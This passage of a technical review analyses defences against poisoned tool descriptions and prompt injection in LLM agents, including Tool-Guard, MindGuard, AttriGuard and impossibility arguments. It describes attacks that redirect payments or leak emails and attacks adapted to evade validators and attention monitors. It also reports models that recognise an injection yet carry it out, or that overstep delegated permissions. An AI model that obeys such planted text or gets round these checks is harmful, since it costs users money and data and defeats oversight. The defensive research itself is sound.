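Moving tools between groups can also undo the separation. Suppose the agent next proposes a call to the backup tool, and the alignment check rejects it as irrelevant. The loop then moves the backup tool into the Influenced group with the email tool, where its description can influence the email tool again. The researchers also propose grouping tools by MCP server, which makes sense because an attacker usually controls a whole server. However, they don't report testing this, and it would have the same flaw.

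### The AgentDojo and ASB benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated environment in which an agent does office work while an attacker tries to misdirect it. It has 97 user tasks in four suites: banking, travel, the messaging service Slack, and a workspace with email, a calendar and files. A typical task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and a typical attack goal is to send money to the attacker's account.

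Ordinary code scores each trial by comparing the simulated accounts, inboxes and files before and after the agent's work. This avoids using a model as judge, which attack text could manipulate. But the scoring can be too rigid. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that counts as failed if the agent sends the right message and also an extra one. This lowers utility under attack, because a successful attack often makes the agent send an extra message.

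AgentDojo normally puts the attack in a tool's result. Shi, Wang and colleagues put it in tool descriptions instead, and poisoned 5 of the 11 tools in the banking and Slack suites and 12 in each of the two larger suites, or roughly half of all the tools. They chose tools that agents rarely use and aimed the attacks at important ones, such as the tool for sending money. Each suite had one attack goal:

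- Banking: send money to the attacker.
- Workspace: forward the user's emails to the attacker.
- Slack: post messages to a channel for leaks.
- Travel: reserve a hotel.

Each of the 97 tasks has one goal, so every success rate below is based on 97 trials, and one trial changes a rate by about one percentage point.

The second benchmark is much weaker evidence. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten areas, from finance to autonomous driving, with over 400 tools, and counts an attack as successful when the agent uses the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that ASB adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them. Without this step, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. ASB's tools also take no arguments and return fixed answers, so an agent can get a perfect utility score by calling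 every tool it has.

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on ASB with five OpenAI models. They describe the remaining attack success rate as negligible but give the results only in a chart. If they didn't change ASB's tools, the suspicion check had no arguments to examine. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using ASB's numbers altogether, and leaving out the ASB results only slightly weakens the case for Tool-Guard.

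### Results on AgentDojo

In this table, each pair of figures is the rate without Tool-Guard followed by the rate with it:

| Model | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.31% → 1.03% | 64.95% → 68.04% | 59.79% → 58.76% |
| GPT-4o | 43.30% → 2.06% | 76.29% → 72.16% | 54.64% → 58.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.96% → 1.03% | 69.07% → 78.35% | 57.73% → 50.52% |
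| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.58% → 0.00% | 60.82% → 62.89% | 27.84% → 37.11% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.12% → 1.03% | 69.07% → 69.07% | 72.16% → 67.01% |

No more than two attacks got through on any model. For GPT-4o, that means two successes instead of 42.

Stopping an attack doesn't always let the agent finish the user's task, so an attacker who only wants to keep the agent from working can still succeed. On the Slack suite, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 95.2% of the time without Tool-Guard and never with it, but the agent completed none of the user's tasks in either case. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fewer tasks under attack with Tool-Guard than without it.

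The researchers repeated the tests five times with three of the models. With Tool-Guard, attacks succeeded on average 0.82% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 1.54% for GPT-4o and 0.40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model's rate varied by less than a percentage point between runs. Since the repeats used the same tasks and goals, they rule out a lucky run but provide little evidence about other attacks.

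Tool-Guard probably lowers GPT-4o's utility by about eight points, rather than the four shown in the table. GPT-4o completed an average of 69.1% of its tasks over the five runs with Tool-Guard, compared with about 77% over six separate runs without any defence, which ranged from 73.2% to 80.4%. The other two models showed no clear loss.

### Comparison with existing defences

Shi, Wang and colleagues ran five other defences with GPT-4o on the same tasks, again with the undefended rate first:

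| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to ignore injected instructions | 42.27% → 19.59% | 80.41% → 76.29% |
| Tool filtering | Removes tools that don't seem to fit the request | 42.27% → 10.31% | 78.35% → 69.07% |
| Repeated request | Shows the user's request again after each call | 39.18% → 43.30% | 76.29% → 85.57% |
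| DRIFT | Writes a plan with constraints at the start and checks departures from it | 20.62% → 24.74% | 76.29% → 68.04% |
| Progent | Limits the tools with a policy written by a model | 31.96% → 19.59% | 73.20% → 43.30% |
| Tool-Guard | Checks each call and plans again | 43.30% → 2.06% | 76.29% → 72.16% |

Progent and DRIFT faced harder attacks than the rest because the researchers added text meant to mislead the part of each system that writes its rules. Those additions also made the attacks less effective on an undefended agent, so comparing the two figures within a row is better than comparing rows. Even so, Progent did much worse here than in its published tests against attacks in tool results. A policy is a poor safeguard against poisoned descriptions if the model that wrote it had read them.

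An independent test supports two of these results. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same attack text in either a tool's description or its result. For three models on AgentDojo's banking suite, repeating the user's request reduced the success rate of attacks through results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. Tool filtering stopped both kinds completely but cut utility from 64.6% to 27.1%, a much larger loss than Shi, Wang and colleagues found.

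### What the checks and the separation each contribute

The researchers also ran two reduced versions of Tool-Guard with GPT-4o. One kept only the checks. The other also planned again after a refusal, but hid the refused tool instead of moving it to a separate group.

| Version | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-Guard | 2.06% | 72.16% | 58.76% |
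| Checks and hidden tools | 3.09% | 62.89% | 41.23% |
| Checks only | 2.06% | 55.67% | 26.80% |

The checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, so they provide essentially all of the security. The separation helps the agent complete more tasks. With the checks alone, GPT-4o completed 54 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 74 for the undefended agent in the main test. The checks must have caused most of this 20-task drop by refusing legitimate calls. With full Tool-Guard, GPT-4o completed 70, probably because it got another chance to write an acceptable call with the same tool.

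A validator that rarely misses an attack therefore still makes an agent much less useful if its refusals end the task. Separate groups may not be the only remedy. In Ma and colleagues' tests of MetaPermit, agents completed more tasks when they received the reason for a refused call. Sending a reason back is much simpler than planning twice at every step and would have been a useful fourth version to test.

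Both of GPT-4o's remaining failures happened because the checks accepted a malicious call. In one, the user asked the agent to summarise an article and send it to Alice, while the attacker wanted it to post messages to the leak channel. Shi, Wang and colleagues say the attack was too similar to the task for the model to tell them apart, which is plausible in this case. In the other, the user wanted to list some shared files and delete the largest, while the attacker wanted the user's emails forwarded. Those two requests aren't much alike, so the checks probably also make plain mistakes.

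### Tokens and waiting time

With GPT-4o mini and no attack, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 3.7 times for Progent and 4.1 times for DRIFT. Under attack, Tool-Guard used about 1.39 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

The delay is harder to accept. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long as with the undefended agent, because each call has to wait for several requests to a model. The average travel task went from 12 seconds to 40. Tasks took only 1.2 times as long with Progent, but 7.3 times as long with DRIFT.

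Tripling the number of tools only lengthened Slack tasks from 25 to 31 seconds and workspace tasks from 21 to 29. Someone who leaves an agent to process a batch of invoices won't mind waits this long, but they would be irritating in a conversation. An application could shorten them by skipping the checks for tools that can't change anything or send data out.

### Attacks designed to evade the checks

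Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it, so the researchers tried five adapted attacks on GPT-4o mini. Three added text to the poisoned descriptions to target one or both checks. The other two, PAIR and TAP, are automated methods that repeatedly rewrite an attack based on the results of earlier attempts.

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.31% | 0.00% |
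| Aimed at the alignment check | 9.28% | 0.00% |
| Aimed at the suspicion check | 9.28% | 0.00% |
| Aimed at both | 6.19% | 0.00% |
| PAIR | 15.45% | 2.06% |
| TAP | 13.40% | 0.00% |

These results are weaker evidence for Tool-Guard than they look, because GPT-4o mini resisted most of the attacks without it. The attack aimed at both checks succeeded in only six of 97 trials on the undefended agent. Sakib and colleagues also found GPT-4o mini hard to attack through descriptions, with success rates of at most 14.3% in any suite, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 74.6%. Running the adapted attacks on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had already used in their main test, would have been much fairer.

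The first three adapted attacks also put their added text where the checks would rarely process it. The suspicion check is given no tool descriptions, and the alignment check is given only the description of the tool the agent is trying to call, which was usually clean in these attacks. A better-adapted attack would put its text in something the checks do process, such as a tool's result.

A defense that does well against fixed attacks can do much worse when the attacker adapts. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a filter that removes suspicious text from tool results, and it stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo. When they attacked it on the Slack suite in three stages, the last of which used knowledge of the filter, 30% of the attacks succeeded. Tool-Guard works differently and might do better, but nobody has yet tested it in a comparable way.

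### What the model reads during the checks

The alignment check's template, given in Shi, Wang and colleagues' appendix, includes the name and description of the tool being checked, so their claim that poisoned descriptions never reach the checks is only partly true.

The model that checks alignment reads the description of the tool being called, which may be poisoned. This seldom mattered in the main test because the harmful calls usually went to tools with clean descriptions. But when the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, such as the weather tool that asks for a home address, the model reads the supplier's reason for wanting the address. The suspicion check doesn't read that reason, but the address may well appear in the user's request or an earlier result, in which case the call passes.

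In another test that came close to this case, the researchers poisoned four of the most important tools and added a fake one that resembled the tool for sending money. The attack success rate on GPT-4o mini rose to 19.59% without a defense but stayed in the low single digits with Tool-Guard. This is somewhat reassuring, though the model and the attack goals were the same as before. The application's developer can also easily fix the weakness by providing a description.

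The appendix also casts some doubt on the separate planning. The main text says the model plans in two separate queries, but the prompt in the appendix shows both groups in a single query and tells the model to choose from only one. If the tests used that prompt, the model read the poisoned descriptions every time, and the groups were separated only by an instruction the model could ignore. The published code should show which version was tested and is worth checking before using Tool-Guard.

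The checks are also more lenient than strict contextual validation requires, because both accept a call by default. The alignment prompt tells the model to refuse a tool only if it is completely unrelated to the task, and the suspicion prompt tells it to flag only "clear attacker patterns". In the published example, the attacker's account number is `EVIL123456789`, so a model could refuse it because of its name, without tracing where it came from. When the researchers reversed the defaults, GPT-4o mini's attack success rate stayed near zero, but the name could still explain that result if it was unchanged. Rerunning the test with an ordinary-looking account number would be easy and would show whether the grounding works.

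The suspicion prompt also tells the model to accept any account, amount or recipient from an earlier result, so the forged Birch Printing invoice would pass. Tool-Guard has no rule about which source is legitimate for each argument.

### Attacks and tasks that the tests left out

All four attack goals in Tool-Guard's tests added a harmful call to the task. None changed an argument in a call the user had asked for, although such changes were the most effective attacks in MCPTox. An extra payment is easier to notice than a requested payment with one wrong digit in the account number, so Tool-Guard's success rates may not hold for attacks that change an argument.

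The user tasks were also fairly easy to check. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with 60 longer tasks, each containing at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Four of the AgentDyn researchers also worked on Tool-Guard.

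Existing defences did badly on these tasks. With GPT-4o and no attack, utility fell from 53.3% to 8.3% with tool filtering, 6.7% with Progent and 30.0% with DRIFT. Tool-Guard doesn't commit to a plan at the start, which should help it, but its published tests don't include AgentDyn. To do well on it, Tool-Guard's checks would have to accept a login that the user never mentioned and still refuse a similar-looking request from an attacker.

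Ordinary requests often leave out details the agent needs. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user specifies. Only 18 are fully specified, while 30 leave an argument open and 12 leave open what the agent should do. For the 42 that aren't fully specified, the validator also has to accept information from tool results, where Tool-Guard's suspicion check is most lenient.

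## Can the model's internals or explanations show why it made a call?

A model's internals and explanations can show why it made a call to some extent. In small open-weight models, the attention pattern usually points to the poisoned description behind a bad call, but this is a correlation, not proof of cause. A model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because models sometimes name an attack and carry it out anyway.

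### An acceptable call and its cause

Strict contextual validation checks whether a call is acceptable, but it doesn't identify which text led the model to propose it. For example, one agent fetched documentation through Exa because of Exa's sales language, and that call was acceptable unless the user had named Context7. A call can also be unacceptable when nobody has attacked the agent, as when a coding agent tried to cancel somebody else's job on a shared cluster.

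Even a correct tool call may be based on text that should not have influenced it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 450 tasks in which they had to choose the next action. When pieces of evidence competed, trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions in only 5.4% of cases. The models responded to labels about a source's authority, but untrusted evidence still influenced their actions.

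Finding the cause matters most after a refusal. In the bank transfer example, Tool-Guard separated the email tool from the others, even though the poisoned description belonged to the backup tool. An application that identified the source could delete that description and warn the user about whoever supplied it.

### How MindGuard traces a call

*MindGuard* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) looks inside the model for the source of a tool call. A language model writes one token at a time. Before each new token, its **attention** mechanism gives every earlier token a weight, and a higher weight lets that token contribute more to what the model writes next. The model repeats this in many successive layers, so a tool call leaves a large record of which earlier text the model drew on.

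MindGuard turns this record into a graph:

1. It locates the user's request, each tool's definition and the proposed call in the text. It splits the call into the choice of tool and the argument values, since an attack may change only one of them.
2. It adds up the attention weights from all layers and counts the middle layers most, because earlier research links them to meaning and inference.
3. It removes tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the model is writing. Without this step, average precision on one model fell by 36%.
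4. It calculates how strongly each part of the context is linked to each part of the call.
5. It compares the link from every tool that the agent is *not* calling with the combined links from the user's request and the called tool's own definition. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, it flags the call.
6. It names the uncalled tool responsible, so the application can remove that tool's definition.

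For a part of the context *u* and a part of the call *v*, the strength in step 4 is:

*w*(*u*, *v*) = *E*(*u*, *v*) / Σ *E*(*u*′, *v*), where *E*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ²

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention from token *i* of the call to token *j* of the context, and the sum in the denominator covers every part of the context in the graph. Squaring makes a few strong links count for more than many weak ones.

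In the Birch Printing example, a currency converter's poisoned description supplied a false account number. The weights for the call's arguments might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the context | Payment to the attacker | Payment to the saved account |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Definition of `send_payment` | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Definition of the currency converter | 0.58 | 0.03 |
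| All other definitions | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first payment, the converter's 0.58 exceeds the two legitimate sources' combined 0.40, although a payment doesn't need a currency converter. In the second, the converter has 0.03 and the legitimate sources have a combined 0.95.

### Precision, attribution and cost

The researchers tested small open-weight models, including Qwen3-8b, Qwen3-14b, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. Their main data came from MCPTox, which several of them had helped build. They also took attacks from InjecAgent and RAS-Eval, two benchmarks for malicious tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. All the moved attacks followed one template with an openly worded instruction, so good results on them provide little evidence about subtler poisoning.

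The revised paper, from January 2026, reports that MindGuard had an average precision above 97.6% and named the right tool more than 98.6% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a precision of 94–99%. That range matches the results of an easier test in the paper's first version, in which the harmless calls came from contexts without a poisoned tool. When a poisoned tool was present but the model had ignored it, average precision was 93.2%.

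Neither figure is the precision that a user would see. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and it depends on the threshold, while *average* precision summarises the results over all thresholds. In the revised paper's comparison with other defences, MindGuard's actual precision was between 91.0% and 97.1%, and it caught between 91.2% and 93.0% of the poisoned calls. The first version shows the trade-off for Qwen3-8b:

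| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | Harmless calls flagged, poisoned tool present | Harmless calls flagged, no poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The strictest threshold produces almost no false alarms, and about one poisoned call in eleven gets through. The percentages of poisoned calls caught are consistent with a sample of only 68, so the true detection rate at that threshold could plausibly be from the low 80s to the mid-90s in percent.

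MindGuard added less than a second, and less than 5%, to the running time. It used no extra tokens because it reads attention that the model has already computed.

### What MindGuard can't see

MindGuard treats the called tool's own definition as a legitimate source. It therefore has no basis for flagging a call to the weather tool that requires a home address, or a call to Exa encouraged by Exa's own description. The tests didn't cover such cases because the researchers kept only the MCPTox trials in which the model misused a legitimate tool or ignored the attack.

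The graph also leaves out tool results, so MindGuard can't trace a false account number to a forged invoice. And it might raise false alarms when harmless tools refer to each other, as `create_basket` and `add_item` do.

When an argument is copied word for word, ordinary code can often trace its source without using attention. In an example from Wang and colleagues, CaMeL has a rule that email recipients must come from the user. Its planning model reads a poisoned description and writes the attacker's address into the plan, and CaMeL then treats the address as if it came from the user. MindGuard traces the address to the description, which lets the rule block the email. But a plain text search would also show that the address isn't in the user's request. Attention is more useful when there is no copied text to search for, such as when the model chooses a tool.

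Most developers can't use MindGuard, because commercial interfaces don't give access to attention. The researchers suggest that the companies that run the models could offer it as a built-in feature. Organisations that run open-weight models could install it themselves. The published results don't show whether it would work on the largest commercial models.

### Is attention the cause?

Wang and colleagues claim only that attention is a practical signal that correlates with the source of a decision. To check the correlation, they took more than 12,000 harmless calls and assumed that the true sources of each were the request and the called tool's definition. A randomly chosen source had a higher attention-based weight than a randomly chosen unrelated tool at least about 98% of the time. That is a strong correlation, but they didn't test by experiment whether the assumed sources were the true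 ones.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studied attacks through an agent's stored memories, independently found that attention to the malicious text was higher when attacks succeeded. Attention heads are the separate units that compute attention weights, and the ones that best revealed an attack differed from model to model. This supports MindGuard's decision to combine the signals instead of relying on a few heads.

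Attention Tracker, a related detector that measures how far attention shifts from the user's instruction to outside data, did much worse in realistic tasks. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on 51 samples from AgentDojo's banking and Slack suites, and for most model families it did little better than chance. They attribute this to long, structured tool results, which violate the method's assumptions about where attention goes. A trained classifier helped on other benchmarks but still had trouble with AgentDojo.

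MindGuard measures something different, and its accuracy held up as the researchers added more tools. But *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that MindGuard's published evaluation has no multi-step attacks, and Wang and colleagues list attacks over several turns as future work. Three of them have since worked with Cheng, Yao and colleagues on a different approach, *IntentGuard*, which verifies the meaning of the agent's plan after the model has made its decision. The MindGuard paper had criticised existing defences at that stage for looking at what happened and not why.

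An attacker who knows about MindGuard would try to change the model's decision without drawing the model's attention to the poisoned text. Wang and colleagues argue that this is hard because text usually needs attention to influence a decision, but they concede that they haven't proved it. The closest independent evidence comes from *PISanitizer* (2025), which uses attention to find and remove injected text. Its developers tested it against automated attacks that tried to keep attention low, and it remained effective. They suggest that the attacker's goals of staying unnoticed and controlling the model conflict. The results are encouraging, but they don't rule out an attack that the tests failed to find.

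### Changing the context and running the model again

A more direct way to find a cause is to change the suspected text and see whether the call changes. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one piece of the context at a time and measures the effect on the model's output. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent at each step with the same history but rewrites outside text to weaken any commands in it. If the user asked for a payment and an email demanded a second one, the agent should still attempt the first payment in the rerun but not the second.

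AttriGuard works without access to the model's internals. In tests with four models, it stopped every standard attack, but used about twice the tokens and reduced utility by 3%. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep refining their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other defences that had done well on the standard attacks.

All of these attacks were in tool results. To apply the idea to tool poisoning, an application could replace one tool's description at a time with a neutral one and rerun the model. If replacing the currency converter's description changed the account number, the application would have found the source. With 45 tools, checking every call this way would take a lot of compute, but it would be reasonable for a call that a validator has already refused.

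Asking another model to read the log and name the cause takes less compute but is unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which also argues for changing a step and observing the result, cites a benchmark on which the best such method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

### What a model's stated reasons are worth

A developer could instead require the agent to state, before it acts, what the user wants, why the tool is suitable and where each argument came from. This may improve the decision. In the SPELLSMITH tests, an extra step in which GPT-4o reconsidered each call prevented most attacks, though those attacks came from users and not from poisoned descriptions. Even if the decision improves, the statement may not be good evidence about the call.

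Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the text a prompt injection and still made the harmful call in four of the ten attacks that succeeded against it in Shaikh and Montaruli's trials. Correctly describing an attack evidently doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out.

Those four cases don't show how often a warning fails, because the study doesn't report how often Sonnet 5 named the attack in the 517 trials it resisted. If the model named the attack in hundreds of those trials, a warning would nearly always mean it was about to refuse.

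Claude Opus 4.8 refused explicitly in 223 of the 522 trials it resisted, which suggests that recognition and refusal often go together. But in more than half of those trials it gave no explicit refusal. The older Sonnet 4.5 refused explicitly in just 17 of the 453 trials it resisted.

A model's silence about a planted instruction is therefore poor evidence that the attack worked. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes GPT-5 searching a web page for discount codes without mentioning the planted instruction that had fooled DeepSeek-R1, though GPT-5 fell for a different attack on another task. *INFUSE* (2026) also found that explicit refusals were rare. A model may stay silent because it rejected the instruction or because the instruction had too little to do with its task, and *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct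 Agents* (2026) notes that success rates can't distinguish the two.

A model's explanation can also be wrong about why the model acted. *Bad Memory* (2026) warns that when an attack fails, the model's explanation for refusing an instruction or choosing a safer action may be a justification after the fact. He et al. consider it unsafe to ask an agent to explain its own calls, because an agent that an attacker has already misled can produce a convincing reason for a malicious call.

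### How a validator should use them

A validator should never approve a call because the agent gives a good reason for it. The agent wrote that reason after reading the poisoned description, so the attacker may have influenced both the call and the reason. If the currency converter's description contains the false claim that Birch Printing has changed banks, the agent can sincerely repeat that claim as its reason for using the new account.

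A model's warning deserves more weight than its reassurance. Software that held every call following the words "prompt injection" could have stopped Sonnet 5's four harmful calls. It should hold the call for a stricter check rather than end the task, because a model may correctly identify an attack, ignore it and continue the user's work.

Stated reasons are most useful when ordinary code can check them. The agent could name a source for each argument in a fixed format, such as "supplier list, Birch Printing" for an account number. Code would then look up that entry and reject the call if the numbers differ, however persuasive the rest of the explanation is.

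The application can also use a separate model call to state the task from the user's message alone, much as Zhu and Wang's gateway does for its certificates. The model may still misunderstand the user, but not because of a supplier's text.

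## Which attacks remain when definitions are clear and calls are validated?

An attack can get past both defences if the tool's definition looks accurate and the call looks like something the user wanted. This can happen when a tool's code does more than its description mentions, when a poisoned tool suits the request, when a legitimate tool returns false content, or when the request is too vague to check a call against. In each case, even a validator that works correctly lacks the information that would expose the attack.

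### Code that does more than the description mentions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that is described as a simple lookup, but whose code also saves the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm. In a worse example, a tool for searching local files also opens the searched folder to every account on the computer.

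Suppose a user asks about the weather in Oslo, and the agent calls a malicious weather tool with the argument "Oslo". The tool fits the request, and the argument comes from the user's own words. The call looks the same as one to a legitimate weather tool, so even strict contextual validation has no basis for rejecting it.

Intent certificates can also miss behaviour that a tool's description leaves out. They confine a call to the request only if the tool does no more than the gateway estimated, and Zhu and Wang assume that whoever connects a tool to the gateway describes its effects honestly. Generating the description from the code can reveal the extra behaviour, but only if the source is available and matches the program that runs.

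### A poisoned tool that suits the request

Suppose a user asks an agent to translate a confidential contract, and the agent has two translation tools. One tool's supplier keeps a copy of every text it receives and falsely claims that the tool is certified for legal documents. The agent believes the claim and sends that tool the contract. The call fits the request, because the user asked for a translation and a translator needs the text. In the Birch Printing example, the validator could find a wrong account number, but every value in this call is right.

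Zhu and Wang admit that their certificates alone may miss such a tool if the company permits it and the request allows that kind of action. They recommend adding signed definitions, records of each tool's origin, sandboxing, and monitoring of what tools do. None of these would reveal a copy made on the supplier's computers.

The gateway was more likely to accept unsafe drafts when the attack resembled the task. In a small test with three models, it accepted five unsafe drafts in 24 trials of attacks or ambiguous requests. Two came from the three tool-poisoning trials, and the other three came from the three trials in which the attack inflated an amount. It accepted none in the remaining 18 trials, which included planted instructions and wrong targets. These numbers are tiny, but the 40 unsafe drafts in the larger test were of the same two kinds.

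### False content from an honest tool

WebMCP is an interface that lets websites offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. Google's (2026) security guidance for agent developers distinguishes malicious tool definitions from "contaminated outputs", in which a trustworthy site returns malicious text that someone else wrote, such as a user comment.

A validator can often stop the cruder attacks planted in text the agent reads. If a comment tells the agent to email the user's files to a stranger, the resulting call doesn't fit the request. A false fact is harder to stop. Suppose the user asks the agent to read owners' comments, find out which filter fits a coffee machine, and order it. An attacker has posted a comment recommending an overpriced filter that only he sells. The agent's order for that filter appears to match the request, and the part number comes from the comments the user told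 it to read.

*APEX* (2026) describes the same gap in general terms: a value from an authorised source can be passed to a permitted action as a permitted argument and satisfy every stated constraint. *ContextLure* (2026) concludes that tracing information to its origin doesn't establish permission to act on it, and that a separate policy is needed for this. For the filter, that policy might be a maximum price or a list of approved sellers.

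Google recommends rejecting oversized results, scanning them for planted instructions and marking untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. One way to mark the text is Base64 encoding, which uses about 33% more tokens. These measures make it harder to pass off data as an instruction, but the comment about the filter contains no instruction. In a companion guide for websites, Google (2026) suggests an `untrustedContentHint` label for tools that return users' content, but that label would apply to the honest comments as well as the false one.

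### A request with too little to check

"Pay this invoice" gives a validator much more to work with than "book me a good hotel":

| Question | "Pay this invoice" | "Book me a good hotel" |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive the money? | The supplier, at its saved account | Any hotel |
| How much? | The total on the invoice | No limit given |
| What would be a wrong call? | Another account or amount, or a second payment | Only the user can say |

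A dishonest hotel could fill its listing with invented reviews and charge three times the usual price. The validator would allow the agent to book it, because the hotel and price both come from a genuine search result and the validator has no definition of a "good" hotel that would exclude this one. The application can ask the user for a city, dates and a maximum price, so the validator can enforce those limits. It still can't detect whether fake reviews led the agent to choose a worse hotel within them.

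Agents overstep vague permissions even when nobody attacks them. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle one kind of request from another person, without saying what was excluded. That person then asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of these further requests. After the agents saw examples of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for the other two.

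An explicit boundary from the user can prevent many of these attacks. In 100 other scenarios, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A validator could have enforced that requirement as a fixed rule and stopped the remaining 12% too. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that real users delegate casually and seldom state such boundaries.

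### The argument that some attacks will always work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its context. For example, a doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. They argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks proper, and that a defender who tightens the rules will end up blocking proper actions.

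Their theorem states a narrower version of this. It compares two situations, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has only made it look appropriate. It rests on three assumptions:

- Somebody has already settled which actions count as appropriate.
- The attacker can produce the misleading information without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
- Everything the agent knows when it decides, both verified and unverified, is the same in the two situations.

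Suppose an email announces that Birch Printing has changed banks, and the agent can't tell whether it is genuine. It must then use the new account with the same probability, *p*, in both situations. It falls for a forgery with probability *p* and refuses a genuine change with probability 1 − *p*, so:

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

An agent that accepts the new account 30% of the time falls for 30% of forgeries and refuses 70% of genuine changes. Reducing one error rate increases the other by the same amount, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

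The mathematics is simple, and the theorem's practical importance depends on how often two such situations look identical. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem doesn't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment. They expect, plausibly but without proof, that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent new contexts without limit and each verification method covers only some of them.

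The theorem applies to any method of deciding, including ordinary code, so it also covers validators outside the model. A validator that is shown less than the agent, as Anthropic's is in Claude Code, may face more situations that it can't tell apart. But a validator can obtain a fact that the agent lacks. If somebody calls Birch Printing on a number already on file, the two situations no longer look the same, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

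A rule that allows payments only to saved accounts refuses every change of bank, genuine or not, until the user updates the list. It accepts one of the two errors, blocking genuine changes, to avoid the other. For a small business, that is a minor delay and far better than losing the money. A defence can still be useful despite an impossibility result of this kind if one of the two errors does little harm.

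The paper's most striking experiment is weaker evidence against validators than against models. In 150 scenarios, the user's request didn't authorise an email assistant to send anything, but the assistant's general instructions let it send emails without asking whenever it judged this appropriate. An attacking model wrote emails to make the assistant send one anyway, revised them after each failure, and succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to make permission appear to come from the user. The experiment didn't include a validator that accepts permission only from messages the user wrote, and such a validator should refuse these calls.

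Attackers can also exploit refusals. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studied planted content that makes an agent refuse legitimate work, and found that putting caution first backfired most in the models that were otherwise the most robust. For instance, a false fraud warning about Birch Printing might stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice. Requiring the agent to verify such a warning before acting on it makes the attack harder.

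### Replies to the argument

The main alternative is to stop relying on the model's judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce an explicit policy at every point where the agent can affect something. Outside content can't widen that policy, so even a completely deceived model can do only what the policy permits. People can also read the policy and check it against a specification, which they can't do with a model's judgement.

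This reply is convincing for the invoice but not for the hotel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to turn an ordinary request into a correct policy, partly because the meaning of terms like "sensitive data" depends on context. If a language model writes the policy, its mistakes become part of the rules. Explicit enforcement therefore stops attacks that need a forbidden action, but an attacker can still succeed using only permitted ones.

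*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives another impossibility proof, this one limited to models that process instructions and data through the same internal representations without an enforced separation. It concludes that such models can't perfectly prevent prompt injection, but the proof doesn't rule out a validator in ordinary code that refuses the resulting tool call.

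*The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a developer's blog post from June, takes Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's work to show that any defence strict enough to stop every attack must break legitimate work. The revised theorem does not support a conclusion that strong, but the post's recommendation to use several layers of defence is sound without it.

### Limiting the damage

If a validator can't recognise an attack, the application can still limit what the attack achieves.

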